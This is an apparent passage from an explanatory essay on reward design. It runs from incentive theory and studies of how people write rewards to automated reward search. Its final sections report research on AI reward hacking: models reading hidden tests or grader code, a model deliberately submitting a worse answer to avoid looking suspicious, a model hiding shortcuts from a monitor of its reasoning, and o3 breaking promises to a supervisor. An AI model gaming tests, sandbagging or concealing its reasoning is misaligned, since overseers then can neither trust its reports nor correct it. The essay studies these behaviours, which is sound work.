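With $g=1$, $k=0.2$, $f=0.6$, $\Omega=0.5$ and $d=2$, half of the answers are good and the auditor checks a quarter of all answers. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the audit rate but leaves the share of good answers unchanged. The auditor's rewards determine that share, because the auditor stops checking once bad answers become rare.

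Agarwal and colleagues point out that learners would not generally settle at this balance. They therefore propose adjusting the rewards during training to keep the solver honest with little auditing. This is the opposite of a fixed, simple rule, although each reward remains easy to read.

### AI agents that are paid by results

The theory applies most directly when someone pays real money for an AI agent's results. Suppose a brand hires a marketing agent from a provider. The provider can run it cheaply, with a 30 per cent chance of a successful campaign, or spend 2 more on computing and raise the chance to 50 per cent. The brand cannot see which option the provider chooses. To make the extra computing worthwhile, the brand must pay a bonus of $2/(0.5-0.3)=10$ for success, or 5 on average. The bonus costs the brand money and the provider may refuse fines, so all the earlier trade-offs between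 exact and simple contracts apply.

In this case the provider is the agent in the economic sense. Whether the payment also affects the AI system depends on how the provider built it. As *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out, an incentive affects a system only if it enters the system's decision problem.

AI systems also delegate work to one another. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) compares a system that assigns tasks to specialised systems with an employer who cannot observe effort. When several systems share the return from joint work, each may do too little. One that receives a quarter of the return has a reason to work only while a quarter of the extra output is worth more to it than the effort required. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) varies this share to test whether language models stop working where the theory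 predicts.

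## What experiments show about simple and elaborate rewards

Experiments with learning systems only partly support simple rewards. A reward of one point for success and nothing otherwise can work best on an easy task, but on a hard task the system may succeed too rarely to learn. Rewards for intermediate steps help it learn, but they also give it more ways to score without doing the task. Most of the experiments compare how well systems perform under different rewards. They provide less evidence about monotonicity because they rarely change only the shape of a reward.

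### Four numbers chosen by experts

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people who knew reinforcement learning to write a reward for a version of Singh and colleagues' simulated animal. The animal scores by staying fed but cannot eat while thirsty, and in this version it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants had an hour to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

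Only 14 of the 30 final rewards made the intended behaviour best wherever the food and water were. Another 11 worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners of the grid, but failed when they were further apart.

One participant's reward gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. This reward is easy to read and never gives a fed animal less than a hungry one, but the animal's best behaviour under it is to keep drinking and never eat. An animal that stays by the water earns 0.5 at almost every step. If the food is nine steps away, a successful trip earns 4.5 on the way there and about 10 while the animal eats, then loses 0.45 on the way back. That is about 14 in 28 steps, no more than the animal could have earned by staying by the water. On six trips out of ten, it also gets thirsty before it reaches the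 food.

If the food is only three steps away, a successful trip earns about 11 over 16 steps, compared with 8 for staying by the water, so the same reward works. Most participants (83 per cent) had chosen their reward values by comparing how good each state seemed. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

How well a reward worked also depended heavily on how the system learned. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by the score the animal achieved with them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For 107 of the participants' own rewards, the correlations between the rankings from four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

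The table shows four of these rewards. PPO, A2C and DDQN are standard learning algorithms, and each point is one step without hunger, counted over all of training.

| Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Best of the 107 with both PPO and A2C |
| −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Best behaviour is to keep drinking if food is far away |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | About 138,000 points with DDQN |
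| −5 | 15 | 5 | 100 | About 1,000 points with DDQN |

The top row is the designer's own score. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 29 of the 30 participants changed it. So for this task, the evidence favours starting with the plain score and adding to it only if learning stalls.

One participant tried the reward in the third row and then submitted the one in the fourth. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, and they found it in 15 of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy cases. Their test is quite strict. It counts a choice as overfitting if any of the person's other rewards did better by 20,000 points, out of a possible million, with any of three algorithms, so someone who chose sensibly for one algorithm could fail because of another.

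Whether a reward rises with the designer's score was a poor predictor of whether it worked. The reward in the third row is higher when the animal is hungry than when it is fed but thirsty, yet DDQN learned much better from it than from the reward the participant submitted. The reward in the second row is never lower when the animal is fed than when it is hungry, but it can stop the animal from eating at all.

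### Helping people judge a reward

If people misjudge rewards because they look at one number at a time, showing them how the reward ranks whole courses of behaviour should help. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does this. An expert watches pairs of recordings and picks the better one in each pair. If the reward's totals never tie, the coefficient is the number of pairs the reward ranks the same way as the expert, minus the number it ranks the opposite way, all divided by the number of pairs. A reward that matches the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6.

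*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested the coefficient on 11 people who had to choose between ready-made rewards for the hungry and thirsty animal. With the coefficient, their rate of choosing an effective reward rose by 41 per cent.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave eleven practitioners a harder task, which was to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. All eleven could see the total reward for each recording, and six also saw the coefficient. Systems trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

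Results varied widely around these averages. The standard error in the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. One more success in that group would have halved the gap. Even with the coefficient, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

Muslimani and colleagues then had software learn a reward directly from the expert's choices. The usual training method penalises a reward more and more heavily the further it disagrees with a label, so a few mistaken labels can distort the result. They limit this penalty. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards for the two recordings, and $y$ is 1 if the expert preferred the first and −1 if the expert preferred the second, the loss for each pair is

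$$1-y\tanh\big(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sensitive the loss is to the difference. The loss can never exceed 2. If the learned reward favours the wrong recording by 10, the usual loss is about 10. With $\alpha=1$, the new loss is about 2.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that for very large $\alpha$, mistaken labels do not change which reward is best if each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct labels. In three simulated control tasks, the learned rewards did at least as well as those trained in the usual way. This protects the designer against errors in the labels, but a system can still exploit a reward that fits the labels and is wrong about behaviour the expert never saw.

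People without AI training can usually tell what behaviour some rewards will produce. In *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), 15 participants saw a table of points for a robot and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They were right 91 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent when they instead saw a list of goals, such as which objects should end up where.

Writing an objective was harder. Another 15 people watched a robot and wrote down what would make it behave that way. Their rewards were correct 47 per cent of the time and their goals 18 per cent. The goals were often wrong because people listed something the robot did along the way, such as holding a suitcase, as a final goal. When five new participants saw videos that marked which facts had stopped being true, 67 per cent of their rewards and 73 per cent of their goals were correct.

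These results support readable rewards only for simple tasks. The robots' surroundings were predictable, and the robots could not get stuck in loops. A reader therefore did not face the problem that the experts missed in the study by Booth and colleagues, where the animal could keep collecting a modest reward by staying in one place.

### Rewards found by search

Singh and colleagues found their reward by trying every candidate. Newer searches use the results of training with earlier candidates to propose better ones. Many have a language model write the candidates as short programs, which people can at least read.

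Eureka, an early method of this kind, refines only the best candidate from the latest batch. *R^2E* (2026) points out that this can throw away a good reward when the next batch is worse. It keeps a pool of the best rewards found so far, and it did better than earlier methods on 14 robot tasks. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) found that robots navigated better among pedestrians with rewards from such a search than with rewards written by people.

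Studies of automated reward design often compare a search method with other search methods instead of with people. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let a language model consult the full record of earlier attempts, including failed programs and the training curve for each part of a reward. They had found that 77 per cent of the candidates in an older method neither improved on the best reward nor informed a later attempt. With the same number of candidates, their method's average success rate on ten robot-hand tasks was 29.9 per cent higher than the average of five other automated searches. This is good evidence that their search is better, but it does not measure the advantage of an elaborate reward over a simple one.

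A search of this kind needs a trustworthy score for the finished behaviour. The designer may know exactly what counts as success and use the elaborate reward only to help the system learn. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) removes the need for the designer to supply the score by having a language model derive it from a written description of the task. If the derived score is wrong, a better search will only find rewards that do better on the wrong score.

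Some of what a search finds carries over to other tasks. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) evolved whole learning programs, of which rewards were only one part. A program evolved on a simple walking task outperformed the standard program on seven of eight other tasks and did worse on the eighth, a hopping robot. Fixed formulas that compress large numbers carried over well, while parts that depended on running averages did not.

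### A searched reward meets a new exploit

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested the same reward for both transfer and exploitation. The systems learned to find keys and open doors in small grid worlds. They earned the ordinary reward for finishing the task, plus an extra reward for seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door.

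Each kind of event satisfies a "need" $h_k$, which starts each attempt at 0.5 and can range from 0 to 1. The search chose a weight $w_k$ for each need, how much an event relieves it and how fast it grows back. The extra reward at each step is the fall in

$$V(h)=\sum_k w_k h_k^2 .$$

A complete reward therefore has 12 adjustable numbers. As with the potentials described earlier, the total extra reward over an attempt depends only on the needs at the start and the end.

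Metoyer ran two searches with 120 candidate rewards each. One drew candidates at random, and the other used CMA-ES, a method that concentrates on regions where earlier candidates did well. Each candidate's score was its average success rate during training, with three runs on each of two tasks. The three best candidates from CMA-ES averaged 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the three best random ones. In new runs, the CMA-ES candidates fell to 0.56 and the random ones rose to 0.63, so the apparent advantage of CMA-ES had been largely luck. In the final evaluation, the reward chosen by CMA-ES had no statistically significant advantage on the two training tasks.

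The reward chosen from the CMA-ES search beat the plain task reward, a novelty bonus and the reward chosen from the random search on a third task that the search had never used. Systems trained on it still solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. Systems trained on a hand-designed reward solved it in all 20. That reward used events specific to the task, such as opening the door that was locked at the start. On a different task, where the hand-designed reward had to use general events, the searched reward did better. Knowledge of the task seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a computer set the reward's values.

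Metoyer then added a button that set every need to zero. Pressing it gives an immediate reward equal to the current value of $V$, which is about 0.64 at the start. For systems trained on the searched reward, adding the button lowered the average success rate over training from 0.829 to 0.136, which was lower than with the plain task reward.

After one press of the button, the system loses most of the guidance that was helping it learn. Only the need for new views grows back under this reward, so picking up a key or opening a door then earns nothing extra. The size of the payoff alone does not explain the collapse, because repeated presses cannot earn more than 0.64 in total over an attempt, and a system could press the button once and then finish the task. In an earlier experiment with a hand-designed reward, Metoyer found that systems pressed such a button and stopped solving the task, even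 though solving it was still the best behaviour under the reward. Proving that the intended behaviour scores best is therefore not enough to show that a learner will find it.

This is the clearest case here of a simple reward being more robust than an elaborate one. The plain task reward does not depend on the needs, so resetting them earns nothing. But the plain reward and the novelty bonus barely worked on one of the two training tasks, where the average success rate was at most 0.006 over the first million steps. The elaborate reward made learning possible, but it also created the signal that the button could corrupt. Metoyer chose the exploit to target that signal, so the experiment shows that the weakness exists but not how often a system would encounter such an exploit.

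### Simple tests that systems game

Language models that write code often train on a very simple reward, which is whether a program passes or fails its tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases in which models focused on the test instead of the task. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during training, sometimes searched for the grading program and read it. In another case, a user asked for an odd number while visible grading information rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

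One of the cases closely resembles the six-outcome example. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that one of its Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the six-outcome example, the optimal schedule pays nothing for the best result, so an agent who can discard output reports a slightly worse one. Similarly, if a grader treats perfect scores as evidence of cheating, a system that can lower its own score can avoid suspicion by doing so.

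A simple penalty can also make cheating harder to see. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts. The run did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

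During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts it took at the start.

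In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, since models often learn more of them as training goes on. The penalty was easy to understand, but it applied to what the model wrote, and the model could change that without changing how it solved the task. A designer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

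### Models that learn to follow the grader

A model that always does what the grader rewards looks the same as one that does what the developer wants, as long as the grader and developer agree. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and the users or developers want the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks.

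For example, the grader might prefer double quotation marks in code while the developers prefer single ones. Let $R_1$ be how often the first copy uses double quotation marks, and $R_2$ how often the second copy uses them after training on the swapped preferences. If $R_1-R_2$ is positive, the model follows the grader's preference rather than the developers'. Swapping both preferences matters because a model whose only goal was to please users might otherwise take the grader's rewards as a guide to what users like. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the task because models sometimes recognised such statements as a test and changed their answers.

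To check the method, researchers trained three models, each to please a different known target: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The exceptions involved the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four snapshots of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader on coding style. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. Comparisons between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

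In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
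| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when its training documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, and 13 per cent of the time when they described it as rewarding completion. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Both versions of the documents also made the early snapshot break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than either column alone.

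Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. For one choice of coding style, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to exploit its tests. The increase was much smaller in another model, Kimi K2.5, where the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that the tendency grows because finding out what the grader rewards is a good strategy under almost any reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes mathematically how training makes some traits more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many settings, including seeking reward.

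If this is right, making the reward simpler or more readable would not remove the problem. The designer can see from a readable reward what the grader scores highly, but a model that follows the grader and one that shares the designer's aims can both get perfect scores. To tell them apart, the designer has to test what the model does when what the grader rewards conflicts with what she wants.
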